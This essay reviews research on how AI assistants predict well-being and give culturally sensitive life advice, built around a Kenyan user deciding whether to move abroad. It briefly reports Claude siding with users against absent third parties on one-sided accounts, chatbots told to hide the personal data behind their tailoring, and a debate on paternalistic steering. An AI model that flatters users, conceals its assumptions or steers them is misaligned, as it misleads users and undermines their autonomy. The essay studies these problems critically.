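Dissenters are harder to match because they differ from their neighbours in the values an adviser would use to match them. Someone in Nairobi who feels little duty to their parents may gain more from moving than most Kenyans, but could also suffer more from relatives' disapproval. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* summarises research in which people in the United States, Belgium and Korea had better relationships if their emotional reactions resembled those typical of their culture. Differing from the people around them may therefore harm dissenters' relationships, but the finding doesn't show that conforming would help. They might benefit as much from moving to a place where more people feel as they do.

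An adviser could look for people abroad who share a dissenting user's values, and for dissenters at home whose relatives are like the user's. The first group's experience shows what the user may enjoy about leaving, and the second group's shows how leaving may hurt them. Neither group will be large in any existing survey.

### Women whose expectations may be low

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a paid job, and few wives in her district have one. Wives there without jobs may report being satisfied partly because they have adapted to having few options, and interviewing more of them won't correct for this.

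Women from the same district who have lived both ways, such as those who started work after marrying, would be a better source. They are still a selected group, since women whose husbands objected most may never have started working, and those who disliked their jobs may have stopped.

A fall in a woman's satisfaction after she starts work would also be hard to interpret. Work may broaden her expectations, as higher education apparently did for the Turkish men, so she could rate her life lower even though it has improved. The adviser should therefore also consider outcomes that depend less on expectations, such as her own income, her safety and how often she felt worried or sad the day before. If these improve while her satisfaction falls, she has reason not to treat the fall as a warning.

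### People with no data at all

If a country has no local data, s is in effect infinite and w is zero, so the formula returns the worldwide average. With the invented figures, the adviser would expect an effect of +0.20, and the effect in 95% of countries would fall between −0.09 and +0.49. The adviser would tell a user there that the chance of gaining is 60%, compared with 55% for the Kenyan user. The estimate is higher only because nobody has collected local data, which might have lowered it.

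Even this answer depends on the statistical assumption of *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect the new country's effect to be higher or lower than those of the countries already studied. Meager warns that a hierarchical model provides no information about places that don't meet this condition, and limits her own conclusions to sites where researchers could plausibly have run a microcredit trial.

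Countries without surveys tend to be poorer or more dangerous than those with them, and both differences could change how a move affects a person. If researchers know how such a factor alters the effect, they can include it in the model, but they still have to assume the pattern holds beyond the range they observed. An honest adviser would tell a user in a war zone that it has no relevant outcome data, and would help with the decision in other ways.

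### What would be fair to each population

A developer with a limited budget for follow-up interviews has to decide which users to interview. Suppose 95% of users belong to group A and 5% to group B, ratings in both groups vary by 2 points, and the developer can pay for 10,000 interviews. The adviser estimates each group's average outcome separately. The last column shows the squared error averaged over all users.

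| Interviews with A and B | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 and 500 (in proportion to users) | 0.021 | 0.089 | 0.00080 |
| 8,134 and 1,866 (lowest average error) | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.00057 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 (equal accuracy) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.00080 |

The best argument for the greatest average accuracy is that it gives every user equal weight. Moving from the second row to the third makes predictions slightly worse for 95 of every 100 people and better for the other five. The best argument for equal accuracy is that a member of group B faces the same decision with the same stakes, and should not get a worse answer because they belong to a small group. People in less-studied groups may also have fewer other sources of advice.

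Interviewing users in proportion to their numbers is hard to defend on either ground, although it looks neutral. Its average error is the same as the equal split's, and group B's standard error is more than four times group A's.

Partial pooling creates a similar conflict. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that pooling subgroup estimates reduced overall error across its simulations but introduced some bias. The bias falls mainly on unusual groups. If moving really lowers satisfaction by 0.40 points in some community, the weights from the Nairobi example would produce an average estimate of about −0.02. An AI using the method that works best across all communities would therefore tell people in this one that a harmful move makes almost no difference.

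Some of this conflict is avoidable. Roth and Tolbert describe *multicalibration*, which adjusts a model until its average prediction matches the average outcome in each of many overlapping groups. Each correction also lowers the model's overall squared error, so making it right on average about a minority need not make it worse overall. But the smaller the smallest group is, the more data this requires. A developer who samples at random would have to follow about 200,000 people to hear from 200 members of a group that makes up one in a thousand users.

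Giving each community a say in the standard is a separate issue from accuracy, because someone must first decide which outcome to predict. An accurate forecast of personal life satisfaction is of little use to people who judge a move by its effect on the family. Laukkonen and colleagues call for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, and warn that AI systems will otherwise tend to serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them.

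But a community's choice can make the adviser's predictions less accurate. If it chooses family harmony and no panel survey has measured that, the adviser must predict it from much weaker evidence. It is also unclear who speaks for the community. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, and leave the question open. In a dispute over whether a daughter may move away, her elders and her friends could each claim to represent local values.

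The strongest objection to local calibration is that it entrenches local norms. Where neighbours shun divorced women, those women will report unhappy lives, and a well-calibrated assistant will predict unhappiness for the next woman who thinks of leaving her husband. If that prediction persuades her to stay, divorce remains as unusual and shameful in the district as before.

Calibrating advice to the world as a whole imposes the majority's experience and ideals on everyone else. If developers weight people by how often they appear in surveys, rich countries dominate. If they weight by population instead, India and China have the most influence, which is not clearly better for a Kenyan user. The choice of outcome can also introduce bias, because people in different cultures consider quite different levels of happiness ideal.

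The second fault seems easier to remedy, by collecting more local data and letting users choose the outcome. The first calls for a fuller answer rather than a less accurate one. The woman considering divorce needs to know how her neighbours are likely to treat her, and a more favourable worldwide average would leave her unprepared. She also needs to know how divorced women fare in the nearest city, or where they have work and friends. The local average describes women who stay in the district, and she may not have to stay.

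## Checking what a language model already assumes about happiness abroad

A language model will answer the Nairobi question even without Kenyan data. Its training text contains a great deal about money, ageing parents and loneliness, much of it from richer countries. The associations it learned from that text can affect its answer even after a developer adds survey results. Researchers test these associations by asking models to predict how satisfied people are with their lives, then comparing the predictions with those people's own ratings.

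### Predicting 64,000 ratings

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) checked what language models assume about happiness in different countries. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values and circumstances. For 1,000 respondents in each of 64 countries, they wrote a short profile that named the country and covered up to 46 items, such as age, income, health and trust in the police. Four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 without seeing the person's own answer.

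The predictions missed by an average of 1.57 points for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, compared with 1.37 for a linear regression. Guessing the overall average, 7, for everyone would miss by roughly 1.8, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. Gemma's predictions were therefore hardly better than that guess, despite using dozens of facts about each person. One reason is that they averaged 6.0, a full point too low, according to the July 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*. All four models did worst with people who rated their lives 4 or lower.

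The predictions also varied too little between countries. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other characteristics, people's real ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level, and Llama's within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models did not predict this. They also predicted ratings only modestly below average for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

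The models usually got the direction of an association right and its size wrong.

| Characteristic | In the survey | In the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Much more satisfied | Smaller rise |
| Higher income, poorer and richer countries | Steeper rise in poorer countries | Nearly the same rise in both |
| Feeling free to run one's own life | Much more satisfied | Smaller rise |
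| More education, other things equal | Little difference | Clear rise in most models |
| Thinking democracy important | Small difference | Larger difference |
| Unemployment or poor health | Less satisfied | Even less satisfied |

An adviser with these assumptions would understate the benefit of a pay rise to the Nairobi user and overstate it to somebody in a rich country. It might also recommend another degree too readily.

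### Two proposed causes

Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame part of the problem on limited training data. Errors were smaller in countries with higher incomes and more internet users, which presumably supply more of the training text. But the models were also least accurate for dissatisfied people, who are more common in some of the poorest countries, so the same pattern could appear even if the training data covered every country equally.

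Their other explanation is that models rely on similarity of wording. Public writing often presents education as a mark of success, for example, so a model may link it to satisfaction more strongly than surveys do. To test this, the researchers invented facts that no model could have read before. In one scenario, fabricated research papers reported that listening to unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowers it. The models then predicted satisfaction for survey profiles with one extra detail. This was either one of those two or one of five in between that the papers hadn't mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

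The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from the unicorn end to the dinosaur end. If the models had applied only what the papers reported, the in-between details would have made no difference. Swapping the papers' conclusions reversed the slope, and papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved the same way, but not by a statistically significant amount.

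The experiment is good evidence that these models extend a finding to things described in similar words, but it is less clear that doing so was wrong here. A person who had read only that unicorns help and dinosaurs harm might also guess that dragons harm. The models were trained on a great deal of text about education, so their mistake there may have another cause. Extending findings this way is most dangerous in advice when one phrase can describe people with different lives, such as "dependent parents".

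### One added sentence

Some of the clearest overestimates were in sub-Saharan Africa. Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya were about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. The researchers then told Claude, in one sentence added to the prompt, that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa tends to be lower than in many other regions, and reran the predictions for 14 countries.

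Predictions for all four African countries fell below the American level, closer to the real ratings but still not matching them. However, errors also changed in Latin America and in a group that included Germany and Japan, though the sentence mentioned none of these places. The sentence also seems to have changed how much Claude's predictions depended on individual characteristics such as income. A developer who corrects a model this way therefore has to recheck every country, including those the model already predicted well.

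This repair would help the Nairobi user less than it seems. The sentence is about average satisfaction, but a choice in Kenya depends on how much a pay rise or living apart from family matters there. The sentence also applies only to life satisfaction. Kenya scores above Sweden on the Global Flourishing Study's broader index, so a model that applied the sentence to African lives in general would underestimate their meaning and relationships.

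### The regression's advantage, and newer models

The regression had a large advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the same survey, whereas the models had no ratings to learn from. Seen that way, coming within 0.2 points of it is a respectable result for GPT and Llama. The prompts also asked for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's own scale runs from 1 to 10. Neither point explains why the countries looked so alike, since that finding compares the predictions with people's own ratings. (Some of the real differences may come from how people use the scale, but a model that predicts ratings should reproduce those too.)

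All four models were small and are now old. In September 2026 one of the researchers tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in 66 countries. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports that the predictions still varied too little from person to person. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 for people's ratings and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models' predictions.

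A narrow spread is not necessarily a fault. The best single guess for a profile is the average rating of everyone who fits it, and such guesses vary less than people do:

standard deviation of ideal predictions = r × standard deviation of ratings

where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. With r at 0.6, ideal predictions would have a standard deviation of about 1.3. The regressions in Powdthavee's study produced too narrow a spread as well.

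The same explanation doesn't work for country averages. Averaging 1,000 people cancels nearly all the individual variation, leaving a standard error of about 0.07, so a predictor with good information about the countries would reproduce most of the differences between them. Powdthavee doesn't report national averages or average errors, so it's unclear whether 2026 models still make countries look too similar.

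The newer models do reproduce one subtle pattern, which is that poorer people's ratings vary more than richer people's. This pattern also tended to be stronger in the predictions for countries where it was stronger in the survey, with rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.80. Powdthavee left Iraq out of that comparison because many Iraqis' recorded income and satisfaction are nearly identical, which looks like a fault in the data. Iraq's very low score in the 2025 study comes from the same survey wave and may be wrong for the same reason.

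On income, the newer models err slightly in the other direction. Each step up a ten-step income scale goes with a rise of 0.22 points in people's ratings and 0.24 to 0.28 in the models' predictions. Unlike the 2025 figures, these don't adjust for other factors. Richer people also tend to be healthier and to feel freer, so a model could produce these figures by exaggerating the importance of health while still underrating money. The figures also don't show whether the newer models' predictions reflect the fact that income matters more in poorer countries.

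### Family or self in the advice

A model could predict ratings badly and still give sensible advice, or the reverse, so researchers have also examined advice directly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which closely resembles the Nairobi question, an eldest child with ageing parents gets a career opportunity abroad. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored the answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

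The answers leaned toward the individual. In eight of the nine countries outside the United States, the average score was at least 3.5 under every version of the question, and in India it was about 3. The Nigerian versions best isolate the effect of stating a nationality, because they were all in English. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.78. Naming the country lowered the average from 3.95 to 3.50 for dilemmas in Chinese, but made almost no difference for those in German (4.10 and 4.15).

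With the country stated, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's answers 0.14 points toward the group and Gemini's 0.14 points toward the individual. GPT-5.4's answers did not change significantly. These effects are small, and each country average is based on only 30 answers, and no human judge scored them.

The paper's main result is less secure. It rates the advice 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the widest gap in Nigeria. For four of the ten dilemmas, it measures local values with two World Values Survey questions that it describes as being about authority and gender roles. Powdthavee lists the same two questions as confidence in the government and in universities, as do Pataranutaporn and colleagues. If they are right, much of the comparison with local values is meaningless. The paper's claim that models wrongly treat Japanese users as group-minded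 depends on the same method.

Models don't favour the individual on every subject. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether models would enforce a local norm or allow a personal preference, such as starting to eat while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. Changing the country shifted their choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. They allowed the preference more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and enforced the norm more often in most of Asia and the Middle East.

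The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about such scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini and two other models favored the norm more often than these people did, while another model favored the preference far more often. Many of the scenarios concern etiquette, where deferring to a host requires little sacrifice, so the results may not apply to marriage or migration.

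People agreed with one another least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. An assistant that presents "the Kenyan view" of a daughter's duties may therefore sound most convincing to people who don't live in Kenya. Instructing the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender brought two of them closer to the human answers, while the rest stayed about the same or moved further away. Most of the models were small, and all the scenarios were in English.

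Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese, and its Chinese answers put more emphasis on relationships and context. According to the business school MIT Sloan, the researchers collected 100 answers per measure in each language and found the same pattern in ERNIE, a Chinese model.

The language in which a model reasons may affect its answers more than the user's language does. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese. To find out why, the researchers had nine models judge nearly 1,900 dilemmas in each language while reasoning in either one. Changing the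 language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. If this holds for other languages, someone who writes in Swahili could get different advice depending on whether the model reasons in Swahili or English.

### When wording moves the answer

Critics doubt that such tests measure anything stable. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes the findings of Lu and colleagues. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites research in which small changes in phrasing shifted a model's answers by more than the differences the researchers were trying to measure.

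Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, such as how important God is in their lives, and varied the wording and tone of the instructions. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed measures how much the answer varies when the same prompt is run repeatedly, σ_prompt how much it varies between versions of the instructions, and σ_culture how much the average answers of different models vary. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is as far apart as some real countries.

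But with neutral instructions, every model that the researchers could place on the map landed on its "self-expression" side, much as Tao and colleagues had found for older GPT models in 2024. A high ratio isn't evidence against this shared lean. Its denominator is the difference between models, which shrinks when they all lean the same way, so the ratio rises even though the lean is real. The criticism applies mainly to claims that one model is more Western than another, and to conclusions from a single prompt.

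A model's predictions about feelings also depend on how the question is asked. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums of up to £12. When a model rated each sum separately, even small amounts often got near-maximal ratings. When it rated all of them together, the ratings were almost proportional to the money. A model may therefore exaggerate the benefit of the Nairobi user's pay rise if it rates the rise alone rather than alongside the rent and the missed evenings at home.

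### An audit a developer could run

A developer can check for these problems before a model advises anyone. They can start by having the model predict survey answers for each country, using the survey's exact question and scale. They should use answers the model can't have trained on, ideally collected after its training ended, because tables from older surveys are online.

A regression fitted to every country except Kenya, then used to predict Kenyans' ratings, is a fairer comparison for the model than the 2025 regression because, like the model, it has no Kenyan ratings to learn from. The developer should repeat this for each other country and record whether each country's average prediction is too high or too low, since opposite errors cancel out in the overall average.

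Next, the developer compares slopes, meaning how much predicted and actual satisfaction change with income, company, health and freedom within each country. Comparing averages isn't enough. For example, suppose a move would raise a Kenyan user's income by two steps but end regular contact with family.

| | Error in Kenya's average | One income step | Losing regular contact with family | Total for the move |
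|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | | +0.35 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| Model A | 0.0 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Model B | +1.0 | +0.35 | −0.60 | +0.10 |

Model A leads to the wrong decision even though it predicts Kenya's average happiness exactly, while Model B leads to the right one despite overestimating everyone's happiness there by a full point.

A model can even get the direction of a relationship wrong. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (Ke, 2025) simulated people from different regions of China. More extraverted people were happier in the human data but less happy in the simulated data.

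To isolate what a model assumes about money, the developer can copy a test in which Powdthavee gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten income levels in turn and changed nothing else. Claude's predictions rose by 0.15 points per income level, well below the 0.26 when comparing different people. The survey slope used for comparison must adjust for the other facts in the profile. Even then, it may partly reflect selection, so where a panel survey has followed people who moved, their change in satisfaction is a better target.

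The last step is to change only the user's country and keep the dilemma the same. The developer writes the Nairobi question in, say, 20 different ways, runs each version once with "I am from Kenya" and once with "I am from Denmark", and scores how strongly each answer favours moving. If the 20 differences between the paired answers have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√20. If the average difference is 0.4 points and s is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.13, so the country probably affects the advice. A single pair of answers could not show this. Running each prompt several times would also show how much the answers vary by chance.

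Real users seldom state their nationality. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test with simulated users in East and Southeast Asia, has them mention practices instead, such as needing halal food. The developer could likewise have the Nairobi user mention a *chama*, a Kenyan savings group, and could also run the question in Swahili. If the developer later adds facts about Kenya to correct the model, they need to repeat all three steps for every country.

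The Kenyan and Danish answers can reasonably differ, since pensions and family duties differ. But the difference should shrink once the user supplies the facts that the model had inferred from nationality. The developer can add to both versions that a sister lives with the parents, and that the parents have enough money and want the user to go. If the model still urges the Kenyan to stay and the Dane to leave, it is giving more weight to nationality than to the facts the user supplied.

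## Turning evidence about groups into advice for one person

Even a model that passes such an audit can only predict how groups tend to fare. The Nairobi user has asked about one job and one pair of parents, so the assistant has to decide what to ask, what to assume and how much of the evidence to pass on.

### Asking before advising

A question is worth asking if an answer to it could change the advice. Knowing whether the parents can manage alone clearly could change advice about a move, but knowing the user's profession probably wouldn't. The assistant mostly needs to know what the user wants to protect, who would look after the parents and how hard it would be to move back.

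People's first answer about what they want is often incomplete. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an automated interviewer asked people what their wish would make possible. Many began with productivity, then turned to life outside work. One Colombian office worker said working faster with AI had given them time to cook with their mother. If the Nairobi user wants more money to pay for their father's treatment, the new employer's health insurance may matter as much as the salary.

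Questions also help when the assistant has heard only one side. Anthropic found in its study of guidance conversations that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. If the Nairobi user writes "my parents expect me to stay", the assistant should ask whether the parents have said so.

The assistant should ask how the user expects to feel before it quotes anyone else's experience. A user who has just read that most people who moved were glad they did will probably adjust their forecast to match, which makes it less useful to combine that forecast with other people's experience.

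If an AI asks too many questions, some people will leave before they get any advice. Leading questions are worse because they suggest the answer, as in "As a Kenyan, do you feel you owe it to your parents to stay?" A provisional answer with one or two open questions is usually enough.

### What personal details changed in a five-day trial

Giving a model information about the user so that it can tailor its answers is called *personalisation*. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report a Google DeepMind trial of its effects on relationship advice. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about subjects such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

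- The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions.
- The memory chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey chatbot received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire, which covered personality, values, life events and cultural influences.

Most of the changes came with repeated use, whichever chatbot people had. They felt closer to their chatbot each day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily changes were small; closeness, for example, rose by about 0.15 points per session from an average of around 4. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, to regret about sharing information, or to how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI in a final test.

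Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. The list of topics also runs from an ideal relationship to past hurts and difficult conversations. If participants took them in that order, that could partly explain why they reported deeper conversations as the week went on.

After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot reported taking up less of its advice than the control group did (0.34 points less with the memory chatbot and 0.39 less with the survey chatbot). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon. But in the first session, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers also acknowledge that its instructions differed from the control chatbot's, which may explain its lower score. In the survey group, the gap had roughly halved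 by the fifth day.

After the five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking others for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant. This could matter to the Nairobi user, because a cousin who has already moved may know things that surveys don't cover.

The memory group's disclosures of personal information rose faster than the control group's, but participants in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in the final test. Both results come from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple comparisons, so they need to be replicated.

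The reported results do not show whether anyone's relationships or wellbeing improved, so a developer can't conclude from them that personalised advice is better. They also don't compare cultures. The researchers tested only facts that participants had stated, not guesses about participants, which earlier research had linked to stereotyping.

### Guessing a user's culture

An assistant could ask the user fewer questions by guessing their culture from their language or location. This often works for practical matters. Someone in Nairobi probably wants prices in shillings and needs to know about Kenyan employment law, and if the guess is wrong, the user will notice and correct it. A wrong guess about values is harder to notice, because it may only make the advice favor one option.

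Language and location are weak evidence of values in any case. Many Kenyans write in English, people in several countries speak Swahili, and a message from Nairobi could come from a Norwegian aid worker. Even the right nationality helps less than one might expect. If country accounts for a share R² of the variation in a value, knowing the country reduces the typical error of a guess to

√(1 − R²)

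of what it was. For work-related values, where about a fifth of the variation lies between countries, that is √0.8 = 0.89, so the error shrinks by only 11%. For the importance of religion, where the share is about half, it shrinks by 29%. Asking the user takes one sentence and should remove much more of the error.

Personalisation can hide such a guess. In the DeepMind trial, the chatbots had instructions to tailor their suggestions without revealing that they had the user's survey answers. That is harmless for restaurant recommendations. But if an assistant assumes that a Kenyan user puts family first and doesn't say so, the user can't tell why it keeps recommending jobs closer to home, and so can't object.

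The same instructions give the example of a mathematics graduate and practising Buddhist who asks for career advice, and they treat the degree as more relevant than the religion. It usually is, but not for someone whose faith rules out certain employers. An assistant can avoid this kind of mistake by stating its assumption: "I'm assuming you'd want to visit your parents often. Tell me if that's wrong." This wording doesn't mention nationality, and the user can easily correct the assumption.

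### Citing other people's experience

Evidence about other people is most useful for testing a forecast the user has made, such as "I'll be miserable there all year". It is less useful once the user has committed to going, unless it shows what helped others settle in.

Some people would rather not hear the odds for people in their situation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, discusses a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Anthropic wants Claude to find out gently what the person wishes to know. An assistant could be just as gentle in finding out whether someone wants to hear divorce statistics before sharing them.

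When an assistant cites evidence, the user needs to know who answered, where they lived and what the researchers asked. Suppose a German survey found that people who moved for work rated their lives slightly higher a year later than similar people who stayed. An assistant that reports those details, rather than saying "Studies show that moving makes people happier", lets a Kenyan user see why the finding might not apply to them.

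Precise numbers can suggest more knowledge than the assistant has. In the invented calculation for the Nairobi user, the chance of gaining was 45%, 55% or 60%, depending on whose experience counted. "About even" is a fair summary of that range, unlike "54.6%". But an assistant can also add so many caveats that the user can't find the answer. The finding and the main reason it might not apply are usually enough.

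An assistant with no relevant survey should not make up a figure from a general impression, since people adjust their forecasts even to invented averages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 update to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "Everyone who moves for work regrets it" is such a premise, and an assistant should question it before building advice on it.

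### When to recommend nothing

An assistant has good reason not to recommend anything if the user only wants to talk, or if the choice depends on which of two things matters more to the user and the user hasn't said. It should also avoid judging a relative it has heard about only from the user.

But holding back can easily become an excuse for vague advice. Askell and colleagues consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and call this "epistemic cowardice". For users who can't afford a professional, a balanced list of pros and cons that ends with "only you can decide" may be all the help they get.

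A conditional recommendation is often possible instead, such as "Take the job if you can get home within a few hours, and otherwise look for one nearer." The assistant can also suggest a way to find out more before committing. Take the earlier invented figures for the Nairobi user, an average gain of μ = 0.09 points from moving, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.8 between people. Someone who could try the move and come back at no cost would keep the gains and avoid the losses, so their expected gain is

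μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ) = 0.09 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37

Here Φ is the same share of the bell curve as before, and φ is the curve's height. The trial move is worth about four times as much as the permanent one. In practice, coming back costs money, the old job may be gone, and three months may be too short to judge. Even so, asking the current employer for three months' unpaid leave could help the user more than a better estimate of the average effect.

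### What people say they want from AI

A developer might try to avoid many of these questions by giving each region the kind of help its people say they want. Anthropic's interviews, held over one week in December 2025, show some regional differences. A classifier assigned each person one main wish. Worldwide, the most common wish was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing and help with managing daily life (about 14% each).

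People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely than people elsewhere to want help starting a business, often because they lacked capital. Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Help with managing daily life was especially popular in North America and Oceania. East Asians were the most likely to want personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%), and they often linked financial independence to family duties. One Korean, for example, wanted money to care for their parents in retirement, and the Nairobi user could just as easily want the same.

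A developer can't learn from these figures what Kenyans want. Only about 2,000 of the 80,508 people interviewed were in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 23,000 in North America, and everyone interviewed already used Claude.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't show whether people's lives improved when they got what they wanted. 81% of respondents said AI had taken a step towards their vision, but this measures progress towards a goal rather than how their lives are going. One South Korean wanted to be understood when a friendship was strained, and talked to Claude more than to the friend because they felt it understood them well. They lost the friend and later called what they had done "a stupid choice". Anthropic has announced a further study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

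The interviews also show why developers find it hard to decide how firmly an assistant should push. About 12% of interviewees worried that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 11% worried that it is too agreeable.

### What developers tell their models

Askell and colleagues list wellbeing and autonomy among the things Claude should attend to when it helps someone. They want it to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Long-term interests come first when serving immediate ones would mean flattering the person or encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

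Claude can express concern about users' choices within their own lives but should respect them, even when the choice is a dangerous but legal activity or a risky personal venture. Claude could therefore tell the Nairobi user that the job looks like a mistake and then help write the acceptance letter.

To keep Claude from imposing its own idea of a good life, Askell and colleagues' constitution for Claude points it to what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. It names honesty and encouraging genuine connection as signs of care, and describes moralising as disrespectful. Not everyone would apply these standards the same way, since frankness that one family welcomes may offend another. The constitution acknowledges that norms vary across regions and cultures, and its ideal is an agent that people from many ethical traditions would find "culturally savvy". It doesn't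 settle whose norms apply when a daughter and her parents disagree. It warns Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect evidence, and the same caution would make sense for culture.

OpenAI relies more on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of rules that nobody can override, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and insisting on an ethical justification first would violate the Spec.

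OpenAI's Model Spec addresses users' longer-term interests through its defaults against sycophancy and its commitment to optimise answers for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the 2025 version, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

Users can also tell OpenAI's models what tone or point of view to take, so someone who wants advice that puts family duty first can ask for it. People who don't know they can ask get the default, which in one set of tests tended to favour the individual in family dilemmas.

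The two companies' rules mostly agree on the Nairobi question, since both companies want an honest answer and leave the decision to the user. Anthropic seems to give its model more room to raise a concern that the user hasn't mentioned. In one example from its constitution, a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might consider whether to address the stress too. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

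### Whether an adviser may steer

Suppose there were good evidence that people in the Nairobi user's position were happier after moving, but the user believes a child belongs near their parents. Should the assistant try to get the user to move?

A paternalist would say the assistant should steer the user if the user is likely to end up happier. The assistant might dwell on the career and mention the parents only briefly. Paternalists can argue that some steering is unavoidable, because any answer has to put something first, and that people's values may reflect how few options they have had. For example, a woman who has never been allowed to work may say she doesn't want to.

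But an average is a poor basis for overriding someone. If 55 in 100 people gain from moving, an assistant that steers all of them to move makes things worse for up to 45. Better evidence would reduce this problem but not remove the main objection, that the user may knowingly prefer a dutiful life to a happier one. Askell and colleagues also point out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make society's views more uniform. Steering would eventually damage the evidence too, because if nearly everyone with ageing parents followed the advice to move, researchers would have few similar people who stayed to compare them with.

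Those who put autonomy first would have the assistant help the user live by their own values, and not bring up how happy other people are unless the user asks, because the user has to live with the result. But values often come with factual beliefs. The user may want to stay because "my parents couldn't cope without me", and that may be false. An adviser would show the user little respect by withholding good evidence that most parents in this situation cope well. A defender of autonomy can accept this and let the assistant correct factual beliefs, as long as it doesn't try to change the user's values.

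Under the informed-choice position, the assistant should openly share relevant outcomes, say which option it favours and by what standard, and help with whatever the user decides. Critics can reply that information also influences people, and that an exhausted user may want a decision instead of more facts. The assistant can reduce the first problem by starting with the outcome the user cares about most. A user who wants a decision can ask for a recommendation, and giving one with visible reasons is different from steering.

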